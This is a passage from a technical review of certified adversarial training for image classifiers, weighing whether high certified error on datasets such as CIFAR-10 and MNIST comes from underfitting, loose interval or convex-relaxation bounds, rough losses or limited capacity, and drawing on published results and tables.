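Their fourth dataset, smartphone recordings of human activity, makes it easier to rule out loose bounds as the cause of high certified error. They trained a network with one hidden layer at radii from 0.05 to 1. Certified test error rose from 22.8% to 81.8%, and the error under a simple one-step attack was within 0.6 points of it at every radius, so the bound was tight and the networks really were that weak. At radius 1, the error on unaltered data was also 81.8%, as it would be for a network that gave every input the same label. Adding layers did not help at the smallest radius, which is evidence against a simple shortage of parameters as the cause.

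*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Kolter and two colleagues, 2018) tested larger networks on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, going from a small convolutional network to one with about eleven times as many parameters cut certified test error from 52.8% to 46.6%. At 8/255, the same change raised it from 79.3% to 83.4%. The larger network trained at 8/255 misclassified 80.6% of unaltered test images, not far below the 90% expected from guessing.

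Some of that failure came from the training recipe. In *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) trained the same two architectures with the same kind of bound and got errors of 75.5% for the small network and 74.0% for the large one at 8/255. The larger network was no longer worse, but its error was only 1.4 points lower with eleven times the parameters.

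The 2018 follow-up paper also includes an experiment that is almost a test for underfitting. After training one network, Wong, Kolter and their colleagues trained a second only on the training images that the first could not certify, and repeated this to build a cascade. With residual networks, the cascade lowered certified test error from 46.1% to 36.4% at 2/255 and from 78.2% to 71.0% at 8/255, although at 2/255 it made more mistakes on unaltered test images. If the first network had already fitted its training set, it would have left few images for the others to learn from.

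Their MNIST results at radius 0.1 show some generalization gap. They estimated the bound from random projections to save computing time, and noted that the noise this added narrowed the gap. But the small network's certified test error was slightly higher with 50 projections (4.99%) than with the exact bound (4.48%). Since test error is training error plus the gap, the noise must have raised training error by more than it narrowed the gap.

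The table below lists the available figures, with all radii in the ℓ∞ norm. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and a tighter relaxation for the final bound. MTL-IBP is the weighted mix of PGD and IBP losses described earlier.

| Data and radius | Training method | Certified training error | Certified test error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST twos and fives, 0.04 | IBP | Far above 0 (plotted) | Not given | Wang and colleagues |
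| MNIST twos and fives, larger radii | IBP | Up to about 50% | Not given | Wang and colleagues |
| 12 random points, 0.08 | Convex relaxation | 0% | No test set | Wong and Kolter |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convex relaxation | Plotted only | 5.8% | Wong and Kolter |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convex relaxation | Plotted only | 34.5% | Wong and Kolter |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Convex relaxation, small network | Plotted only | 52.8% | *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* |
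| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Convex relaxation, residual network | Not given | 78.2% | *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | Not given | 44.0% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | Not given | 42.9% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Not given | 35.6% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | Not given | 64.7% | Mao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | Not given | 67.4% | Mao and colleagues |
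| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | Not given | 64.6% | Mao and colleagues |

The settings that matter most in current research are the ones with no training figures.

### Does certified training hurt generalization?

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared certified and adversarial training on the same architectures. They ran a strong version of AutoAttack on every network, including the certified ones, so missing proofs cannot explain the differences. Their robust test errors on CIFAR-10 were:

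| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's relaxation | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 50.6% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% | 90.0% | 77.2% | 90.0% |

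CROWN-IBP and Fast IBP, a version of IBP with a shorter training schedule, slightly beat adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, but the comparison used a small residual network designed for certified training. Rice and colleagues' results show that larger adversarially trained networks do far better at that radius.

The two 90.0% entries in the last row amount to direct evidence of underfitting. Those networks also had 90.0% error on unaltered images, the error rate of a network that gives every image the same answer in a balanced ten-class test. Such a network must fail on its training images too. But IBP's boxes are a poor match for the round ℓ2 ball, so this collapse is only weak evidence about IBP in the ℓ∞ norm.

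De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for conditions that put certified training further behind adversarial training. They used an artificial dataset with two classes, each on its own sphere around a common centre in ten dimensions, with 500 training points and a network of 100 hidden neurons. They identified three factors:

- **Radius.** Certified training fell further behind as the perturbation radius grew, both on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
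- **Margin.** Moving the spheres closer together increased its disadvantage to as much as 30 points on unaltered data and 35 under attack.
- **Direction.** They restricted the attacker to a set of random perpendicular directions and gradually added more, so that some direction came closer to the shortest path to the other class. The disadvantage under attack grew to 45 points on the spheres, with no change in radius. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 5 points under attack and 15 on unaltered images.

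All three factors were associated with more "unstable" neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the perturbation ball. These neurons make the bound looser. De Bartolomeis and colleagues could not vary the number of unstable neurons on its own, so they could not establish it as the cause.

The workshop paper that preceded this study was titled *Certified defences hurt generalisation*. Its abstract offers two hypotheses, the large number of relaxed constraints and the alignment between perturbations and the "signal" direction. Either could raise training error just as easily as it could widen the gap between training and test error. "Generalisation" here seems to mean performance on test data, which depends on both training error and that gap.

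The 2023 paper doesn't separate them either, because it reports test errors without the matching training errors. It argues that certified training's growing disadvantage on the spheres is not due to a limited sample, since there were 500 points in only ten dimensions. That argument would be stronger if the experiment had varied the number of points.

The adversarially trained networks' results are better evidence. With the same 500 points and the same architecture, these networks did much better on new points, so the sample was enough to learn a more robust classifier. In the experiments on radius, the spheres were 20 apart. Perturbation balls of radius 5 from different classes therefore could not overlap, and a perfect robust fit was possible in principle. Certified training either failed to find a good fit or found one that did badly on new points. The first seems more likely, but the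 certified error on the 500 training points would have settled the question.

### How the answer changes with radius and dataset

A network with a certified test error of 65% on CIFAR-10 could have almost any training error up to about that level. Errors on unaltered images narrow the range. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture with PGD and with certified methods. It has more than 10 million parameters, enough to reach 91.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training.

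Suppose that a certified network's generalization gap on unaltered images is no larger than the PGD network's. The PGD network's gap can't exceed its test error, so the certified network's training error on unaltered images is at least its own test error minus the PGD network's. Its certified training error must be at least as high as its training error on unaltered images, because an image that the network misclassifies can't be certified.

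| Data and radius | Method | Test error, unaltered images | PGD network's test error, unaltered images | Implied minimum training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 32.5% | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 21.2% | 11.3% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.5% | 21.3% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 45.7% | 21.3% | 24.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0% |
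| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 64.0% | 53.2% | 10.8% |

These minimums depend on the assumption about the generalization gap, which nobody has checked. The assumption is reasonable for IBP, since Mao and colleagues say IBP heavily regularizes the network, and regularization usually narrows the gap. The true training errors are probably much higher than the minimums, because the calculation treats all of the PGD network's test error as a failure to generalize and ignores images that a certified network classifies correctly but not robustly.

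The benchmark's experiments with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights also suggest that IBP fits its training data poorly. At 8/255, even the weakest penalty lowered IBP's certified test accuracy from 35.3% to 34.4%, so the final network used none. The benchmark usually increased the penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched, so the two probably matched here without a penalty. IBP's certified training error would then be close to its certified test error of 64.7%.

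At 2/255, a weak penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, but a stronger one lowered it to 54.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty raised it from 19.0% to 19.8%. These differences are small and come from runs with a single random seed, but they suggest that at small radii, networks can overfit somewhat even while fitting their training data poorly.

Poor hyperparameters could also account for part of the error. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched learning rates, penalties, schedules and training radii for the best trade-offs between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. For most methods they found better settings than earlier papers had used, so published test errors often overstate the difficulty of certified training. They also found that recent progress was much smaller than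 claimed, especially at larger radii.

The case for underfitting is therefore strongest for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where networks that fit their training data well would have an implausibly large generalization gap on unaltered images. The case is weaker at 2/255, particularly for MTL-IBP, because networks trained with it may misclassify only about a tenth of their unaltered training images. On MNIST, well-designed networks fit their training data at radii up to 0.3, and the failures come from shallow networks, training at a fixed radius, or relaxations that work poorly at large radii.

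## Why does a bound-based loss leave training error high?

A certifiably trained network can fit its training images badly for two reasons. One is capacity: the loss may be high for every setting of the weights, including settings that classify the images correctly and robustly. The other is optimization: settings with a low loss may exist, but gradient descent doesn't find them. For a given architecture, radius and bound, the two add up:

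final training loss = lowest loss that any weights can reach + the amount by which training misses it.

Nobody can compute the lowest reachable loss for a network of realistic size. But the loss at any set of weights is an upper bound on it, so if a second training run finds weights with a lower loss, the first run had an optimization problem. A shortage of capacity is much harder to prove, because failing to find better weights doesn't show that none exist.

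### Where interval bounds lose precision

Consider a network with two linear layers and no activation function, which multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. If every input can move by up to ε, the outputs can move by

exact radius = |W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε

where the bars again make every entry positive and ε stands for a vector with the same radius in every place. An input affects an output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron. The exact calculation adds up the paths before removing the signs, so paths of opposite sign cancel. IBP removes the signs first, so nothing cancels. Propagation tightness, which Mao and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on IBP, is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius.

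When W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The first output is their sum, 2x₁, so its exact radius is 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds the two to get 4ε, as if x₂ could be at the top of its range for one neuron and at the bottom for the other. The tightness is 2ε/(4ε) = 1/2.

Suppose the first output is the margin between the correct class and its only rival, and a training image has x₁ = 1.5ε and x₂ = 0. Its margin is 3ε. The true worst case is 3ε − 2ε = ε, so the image is robust, but the IBP bound is 3ε − 4ε = −ε. IBP therefore cannot certify the image, and the loss penalizes it as if the network had misclassified it. Scaling up all the weights would lower the exact worst-case loss on this image but raise the IBP loss, because the negative bound would become more negative.

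A better option is for gradient descent to shrink the two first-layer weights on x₂. Their effects cancel in the first output anyway, and once they reach zero, IBP is exact and certifies the image. This works only if nothing else depends on x₂, but the network's second output is 2x₂ and would be lost. To compute both outputs with exact bounds, the network needs a separate hidden neuron for each input, for example with W₁ as the identity matrix and W₂ as twice the identity.

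For larger matrices, exact bounds severely restrict the signs of the entries. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. If IBP is exact and W₁, W₂ and their product contain no zeros, every path has the same sign as the matching entry of W₂W₁. For any two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, the product of the four paths that join them includes each weight twice, so it is positive. The four matching entries of W₂W₁ must therefore also have a positive product, which means any three of their signs determine the fourth.

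In a d-by-d product, the signs of one row and one column therefore determine all the others. At most 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] has one negative entry out of four, so no two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute it with exact IBP bounds.

The assumption about zeros matters because if W₁ is the identity matrix, only one path joins each input to each output, and IBP is exact whatever the signs in W₂. The sign condition thus rules out many dense weight matrices without ruling out the functions they compute. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function to any precision. The limit on capacity therefore applies to networks of a given size, and computing the same function in a form that suits IBP may take more neurons.

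A second calculation in the paper shows how width affects the growth of the box. A linear network compresses d inputs into k hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. If the data vary in only k directions, it can reconstruct every point exactly. But when those directions are random and d is much larger than k, the IBP box grows by a factor of about 2k/π, and even the smallest correct box grows by about √(2k/π). For k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8. With as many hidden neurons as inputs, the network can copy each input and the box doesn't grow.

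### What IBP training does to the weights

The bounds on a newly initialized network are far from exact. For two linear layers with random normal weights and m hidden neurons, the expected tightness is about √(π/(2m)), or 0.056 for m = 500. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it. In Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem, the same build-up of uncertainty makes the starting loss grow with width.

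IBP training then raises the tightness. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues estimated tightness by comparing how fast the exact and IBP boxes start to grow as the radius increases from zero. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within about 0.5% of an exact calculation up to the training radius of 0.05. The table shows their results for one four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT combines adversarial attacks with a convex relaxation and uses no IBP bounds. Its accuracies come from earlier literature.

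| Radius | Training method | Tightness | Test accuracy, unaltered images | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not given |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | Not given |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 2/255, COLT had a tightness below 0.01 but certified 9.4 percentage points more of the test images than IBP. The architecture can evidently support a better certified classifier than IBP training finds, and such a classifier doesn't need high tightness. At 8/255, IBP certified more images than COLT despite being less accurate on unaltered ones. Similarly, in a sweep over many radii with a three-layer network, the pressure towards tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) but increased it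 from 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

Those are test results, but Mao and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy on the training set for networks with 3 to 13 layers, trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Training accuracy peaked at seven layers and then dropped, which is not what we would expect if the networks simply lacked parameters. Tightness fell rapidly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. When they increased the width of the seven-layer network from half to 16 times the usual size, training accuracy kept rising, with diminishing gains, while tightness slowly declined.

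Widening a network helps more when the network is narrow. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST at radius 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803. The usual seven-layer convolutional network is already large, and doubling its width raised IBP's certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 55.9% to 56.2% at 2/255. At 8/255, where the evidence for underfitting is strongest, certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, going from half the usual width to double raised certified accuracy from 18.8% to 19.9%.

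### Tighter bounds often train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* and found that training with tighter ones usually gave worse results, so loose bounds are not the whole problem. They ranked the relaxations by applying each to the same ordinarily trained network and plotting certified accuracy against the radius. A larger area under this curve means a tighter relaxation. This score is unrelated to propagation tightness, which is a property of a network's weights. The certified accuracies below are for MNIST at radius 0.3, after training with each relaxation.

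| Relaxation | Area score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 57.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | 57.3% |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's relaxation. CROWN adapts the lower edge of each neuron's convex region to the neuron's input range. hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable neurons, whose inputs could be positive or negative.

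Jovanović and colleagues explain the ranking by two properties of the training loss. One is continuity, which means that a relaxation's bounds never jump as the weights change. CROWN's lower bound does jump for the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. The bound is 1 when w is between −1 and 0, but it equals w when w is between 0 and 1. An optimizer minimizing this bound would move w down towards zero, step across and land on the plateau at 1, where the gradient is zero and doesn't point back to the lower values. The true minimum of the output is 1 throughout, and in this case IBP finds it exactly.

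Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. Shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient, hold everything else fixed, and write each output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The highest degree that can occur is the sensitivity. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bounds consist of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN it can reach

2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

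where M is the number of neurons in each layer and B is the number of ReLU-and-linear blocks after the first. Five linear layers of 400 neurons have B = 3, which gives more than 10¹². This is a worst case, and a polynomial of high degree can still be nearly flat if its coefficients are small, but the potential for bad local optima is obvious.

The clearest evidence of an optimization problem comes from comparing IBP with hBox. For any given weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so a perfect optimizer could do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Yet hBox certified 74.0% of test images on a fully connected network trained with IBP, and only 57.0% when the network was trained with hBox itself. Training with hBox therefore missed better weights. The 74.0% comes from the best of ten IBP runs, which averaged 70.7%, so the typical gap was about 14 points rather than 17. On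 the convolutional network, the gap was only about 3 points.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% and hBox 20.0%, but this comparison is much less controlled. Jovanović and colleagues trained with IBP for 3,200 epochs but with hBox for only 240, and they estimated the hBox bounds from random projections.

The argument from a perfect optimizer also doesn't extend to CROWN or DeepZ. They are tighter than IBP on ordinary networks but often looser on networks trained with IBP. On one such fully connected network, IBP certified 74.0% of images, while neither CROWN nor DeepZ certified more than 25.5%. So the weights that IBP finds are no evidence that CROWN training missed something better, and CROWN training's poor results could come partly from what its own bound rules out.

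In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues manipulated the jumps directly. They first widened every IBP interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount, which gave a loose but continuous relaxation. They then varied the widening in a sawtooth pattern, which always gave tighter bounds but introduced jumps. With a widening of up to 1.5, the continuous version reached 77.3% certified accuracy on MNIST, and a version with few jumps reached 79.6%. Accuracy fell to 71.9% with 300 times as many jumps, and to 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is the level of a network that learns nothing. Enough discontinuity can make training fail, though ordinary relaxations may contain far less of it.

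Removing the jumps from existing relaxations was difficult. Changes that made CROWN continuous also made it looser, and none of the modified relaxations trained better than IBP.

### How rough is the loss?

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues compared training losses under three bounds on CIFAR-10. They kept the radius at zero for ten epochs, then raised it steadily to 8/255 over the next 120. At the start of the rise, the tighter bounds gave lower training losses: 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 1.20 with CROWN-IBP, against 1.64 with IBP. By the end of training, IBP had the lowest training loss of the three. A failure to generalize can't explain that reversal, since it happened on the training set.

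Along the way, they recorded how much the loss varied along the gradient direction, how far each gradient was from the previous one, and how closely the directions of those two gradients matched. IBP's loss varied little throughout. The other two losses varied a lot, and their gradients kept changing direction, mostly early on for Wong and Kolter's relaxation and in the middle of the rise for CROWN-IBP. Unstable gradients make each step a poor predictor of the next and make optimizers that rely on momentum less effective.

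Certified test error followed the same pattern as the radius changed. On a shallow network, Wong and Kolter's relaxation had a lower error than IBP at 2/255 (48.5% compared with 55.4%), but a higher error at 8/255 (73.0% compared with 71.0%) and 16/255 (82.1% compared with 78.3%).

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the effect of the radius. A linear relaxation bounds each class score by a linear function of the input, with slope g. They proved a limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. For each image and class, the limit has the form

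2ε‖∇g‖ + M‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

where ∇g describes how the slope responds to the weights, M limits the size of the image and K is a smoothness constant. IBP uses flat bounds with g = 0, so only the last term remains. For other relaxations, the first term grows in proportion to the radius. Since this is only an upper limit, a large value permits a rough loss without guaranteeing one, and the measurements are the better evidence.

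To test whether training needs bounds that are both tight and smooth, Lee and colleagues designed a relaxation with both properties, using one gradient step to choose the slopes of its lower bounds. On the shallow network, its certified error was 49.4% at 2/255, nearly matching the tightest method, and 69.7% at 8/255, about a point lower than IBP's. A version of CROWN-IBP with smooth but loose bounds did worse. These results support the idea that both properties matter, although the new relaxation was also tighter than CROWN-IBP, so its advantage over that method can't be credited to smoothness alone.

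### What happens when the loss is smoothed?

If roughness is what holds tight relaxations back, smoothing the loss should help them and do little for IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights θ with its average over random shifts z:

smoothed loss at θ = E[ L(θ + z) ], with every entry of z drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

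Averaging turns a jump in the loss into a slope and fills in narrow dips, but σ must be neither too small nor too large. On a small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a misleading local minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

The average itself is too expensive to compute, so they approximated it in two ways. PGPE, a gradient-free method, shifts the weights in a random direction and its opposite, compares the two losses and estimates the slope from many such pairs. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted settings, and two were enough. After training, a separate strong verifier certified every network, so a relaxation couldn't look bad merely because it was a poor verifier. These are the certified test accuracies for a three-layer network:

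| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

IBP won all four comparisons with ordinary gradients and lost all four with PGPE. This reversal is weaker evidence for the optimization explanation than it appears, because some of it probably comes from a difference in starting points. To save time, Balauca and colleagues started every PGPE run from a network they had already trained against PGD attacks. Such networks have a propagation tightness close to zero, which makes them a very poor starting point for IBP training, and PGPE makes slow progress. In a separate MNIST test with CROWN, PGPE with its standard settings raised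 certified accuracy only from the starting network's 94.02% to 94.19%.

RGS gives a fairer test, because its runs used the same settings as ordinary training. On MNIST at 0.1, it raised certified accuracy from 90.0% to 91.9% with CROWN and from 88.8% to 90.7% with CROWN-IBP, but lowered it from 91.2% to 90.5% with IBP. Smoothing helped the two rough losses and not the smooth one, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN's certified accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The largest improvement was in a tiny MNIST network with about 1,100 weights, where CROWN's certified accuracy rose from 68.5% to 82.7%, about the same as IBP's 82.5%.

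RGS can't smooth out discontinuities the way PGPE can, though, because it averages slopes and a jump has no slope. Its success may therefore come more from reducing sensitivity than from removing discontinuities. Balauca and colleagues also say that other, still unidentified factors may contribute to the paradox.

The paradox is less general than the three-layer results suggest. In a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with ordinary gradients reached 53.2%, well above IBP's 45.4%. RGS added another 1.8 points, so most of CROWN's advantage came from the tighter bound.

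At large radii, smoothing was not enough. At 8/255, the same kind of five-layer network reached 29.1% certified accuracy with IBP, but only 25.3% with CROWN and RGS. The CROWN-trained network's accuracy under attack was 25.9%, so the verifier had missed very little and the network was in fact less robust. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights, CROWN with RGS reached 29.3%, 0.13 points above where it started. They suspect that a network needs stronger regularization than CROWN provides at this radius, because many more neurons are unstable.

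### Can the two causes be told apart?

At 2/255, IBP probably doesn't fit poorly because of a shortage of parameters. Balauca and colleagues' five-layer network has 281,000 parameters and reached 54.9% certified test accuracy with CROWN and RGS. Their seven-layer comparison network has 17.2 million and reached 56.0% with IBP. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3%, so the choice of bound and optimizer made up for a nearly fourteenfold difference in size. These are test figures, but it would be strange if the larger network lacked the capacity to do as well.

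It is harder to tell whether the IBP loss excludes the better solutions or gradient descent misses them. Widening the network can't distinguish these explanations. A wide network can copy a narrow one by setting the outgoing weights of its extra neurons to zero, which leaves the IBP bounds unchanged. The lowest reachable loss therefore can't rise with width, and it may well fall. But wide networks are often easier to train too, so the better training accuracy that Mao and colleagues found could come from either a lower reachable loss or easier optimization. If widening made no difference, that would be evidence against a shortage of neurons, but it wouldn't show whether the bound or the optimizer was responsible.

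Their depth experiment also suggests an optimization problem. They attribute the drop beyond seven layers to stronger regularization, as measured by rising tightness, but a deeper network can also copy a shallower one. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so an extra layer with identity weights passes them on unchanged, and IBP is exact for such a layer. As long as the added layers are no narrower than the ones before them, a 13-layer network can reproduce a seven-layer network together with all its IBP bounds, so its lowest reachable IBP loss is no higher. If its training loss ended up higher, as the lower training accuracy suggests, then optimization failed to find a solution that the deeper network could represent.

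The two causes also interact, so what looks like a restriction on capacity in the trained network can result from how optimization proceeded. Random weights are dense, and in a deep network their IBP bounds are extremely loose. Gradient descent has to move from these weights to ones in which few paths cancel, and it may end at a simpler function because the useful ones are hard to reach in that form. In the two-input example, the loss permits a network that computes both outputs exactly, but a network that drops x₂ is easier to reach.

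Changing the optimizer while keeping the architecture, radius and IBP loss fixed would separate the causes better. A lower final training loss would prove that the original optimizer had missed a better solution. If many optimizers and starting points ended at about the same loss, limited capacity would become the more likely explanation, although they might all have missed the same solutions. The existing smoothing experiments come close to this test, but they mostly report test accuracy, and a small drop in test accuracy with IBP doesn't show whether the training loss rose or fell.

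Any such comparison needs careful tuning. Kaulen and colleagues point out that training settings often interact, so a learning rate or schedule chosen for one width or optimizer may work poorly for another. Two networks can also differ simply because one trades away more accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy.

For IBP at 8/255, we lack measurements of the standard seven-layer network's certified training accuracy across several widths, starting points and optimizers. The results so far suggest that the bound and the radius limit this accuracy, since doubling the width did not help and a tighter, smoothed loss barely improved on IBP's weights. But the smoothing experiment used a much smaller network, and neither result includes a training error.

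## Does more capacity help networks with built-in Lipschitz limits?

A 1-Lipschitz network is certified from its margin, without intervals or relaxations, so the loose bounds and rough losses of bound-based training can't explain a poor fit. Yet researchers who build these networks often say that the networks underfit. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best methods of the time tended more towards underfitting than overfitting, and they set out to add capacity.

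Hu and colleagues started from LiResNet, an architecture that largely the same group had introduced earlier in 2023. It is a stack of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. More blocks and channels raised its certified accuracy, but the gains shrank after about a dozen blocks of 512 channels. Hu and colleagues say that a network of that size still lacked the capacity to overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They give no certified training accuracy to support this, and their learning curves are for test images.

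### How slack builds up with depth

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is intractable, so designers use the product of its layers' constants as an upper bound. The product often exceeds the true constant because different layers may stretch inputs most in different directions. Suppose one linear layer leaves x₁ alone and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. Each has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together they halve every input, so the true constant is 0.5. A certificate based on the product therefore covers only half the radius it could.

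Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that this looseness multiplies with every layer. For illustration, if each block used only 95% of its allowance, a network of 12 blocks would use 54% of the total and one of 24 blocks would use 29%. Hu and colleagues think this is why depth stopped helping LiResNet. Training has to keep the product of the blocks' Lipschitz bounds small, so in a very deep network it restricts the weights far more than robustness requires, and the added blocks contribute little.

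Lipschitz bounds can be especially loose for residual blocks. For a block x + g(x), the simplest bound is 1 + Lip(g). If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, but the bound is 1.5, three times the true constant. LiResNet avoids this by making g linear, which turns the block into a single matrix I + W whose constant can be estimated directly. But a linear block is less expressive, as Mangal and colleagues note. Designers also replace ReLU with MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs and so keeps all of them.

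The finished networks do seem to have slack. These are the results of Hu and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10, with all radii in the ℓ2 norm, as they are throughout this section:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 9.8 |
| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 |

At the largest radius, about a sixth of the test images withstood the attack but had no certificate. For the interval-trained network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, that share was 0.2%. A stronger attack would probably succeed on some of these images. The bound would also be loose even in a shallow network, because it uses one worst-case constant for every input. The figures therefore show that slack could matter, but not that depth causes it.

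### How much can a Lipschitz network represent?

Mangal and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Klas Leino. If differently labelled inputs are always at least 2ε apart, some function classifies all of them correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to the exact distance to the decision boundary. But a piecewise-linear network needs more capacity to approximate this function than to draw a boundary that is merely robust.

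A square boundary in the plane shows why. Four straight lines describe the square, but the points at a fixed distance from one of its corners lie on an arc. A network made of flat pieces needs many pieces to follow that arc, and with fewer, its certificates near the corner will be too small.

Size is what restricts these networks, because large enough ones can come arbitrarily close to the functions they need. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that several 1-Lipschitz architectures can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether this holds for several outputs, which a ten-class classifier needs, is still an open question. There is also a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

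Dividing the scores of an L-Lipschitz network by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions and certified radii. So the claim in *LiST* (2026) that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often hinders expressivity and prevents large margins can't be literally true. The constant does matter during training, because the usual classification loss depends on the size of the scores. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of only 55%, so the loss stays high even for an image certified at 36/255. Rescaling the scores fixes this, and *LiST* treats it as equivalent to changing the constant.

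Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a more formal argument in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels, to derive a lower bound on the training loss that rises as complexity falls. But the bound takes the probability of a prediction error as given. It implies that a simple network that makes many errors on new data must also have a high training loss, which means its generalization gap is small. It doesn't imply that a simple network must make many errors, since even a very simple one can fit an easy dataset. Experiments are still needed to determine whether CIFAR-10 is too hard for a given Lipschitz network.

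### Adding dense layers

Hu and colleagues changed LiResNet one step at a time and measured certified test accuracy at 36/255:

| Change | Kept? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
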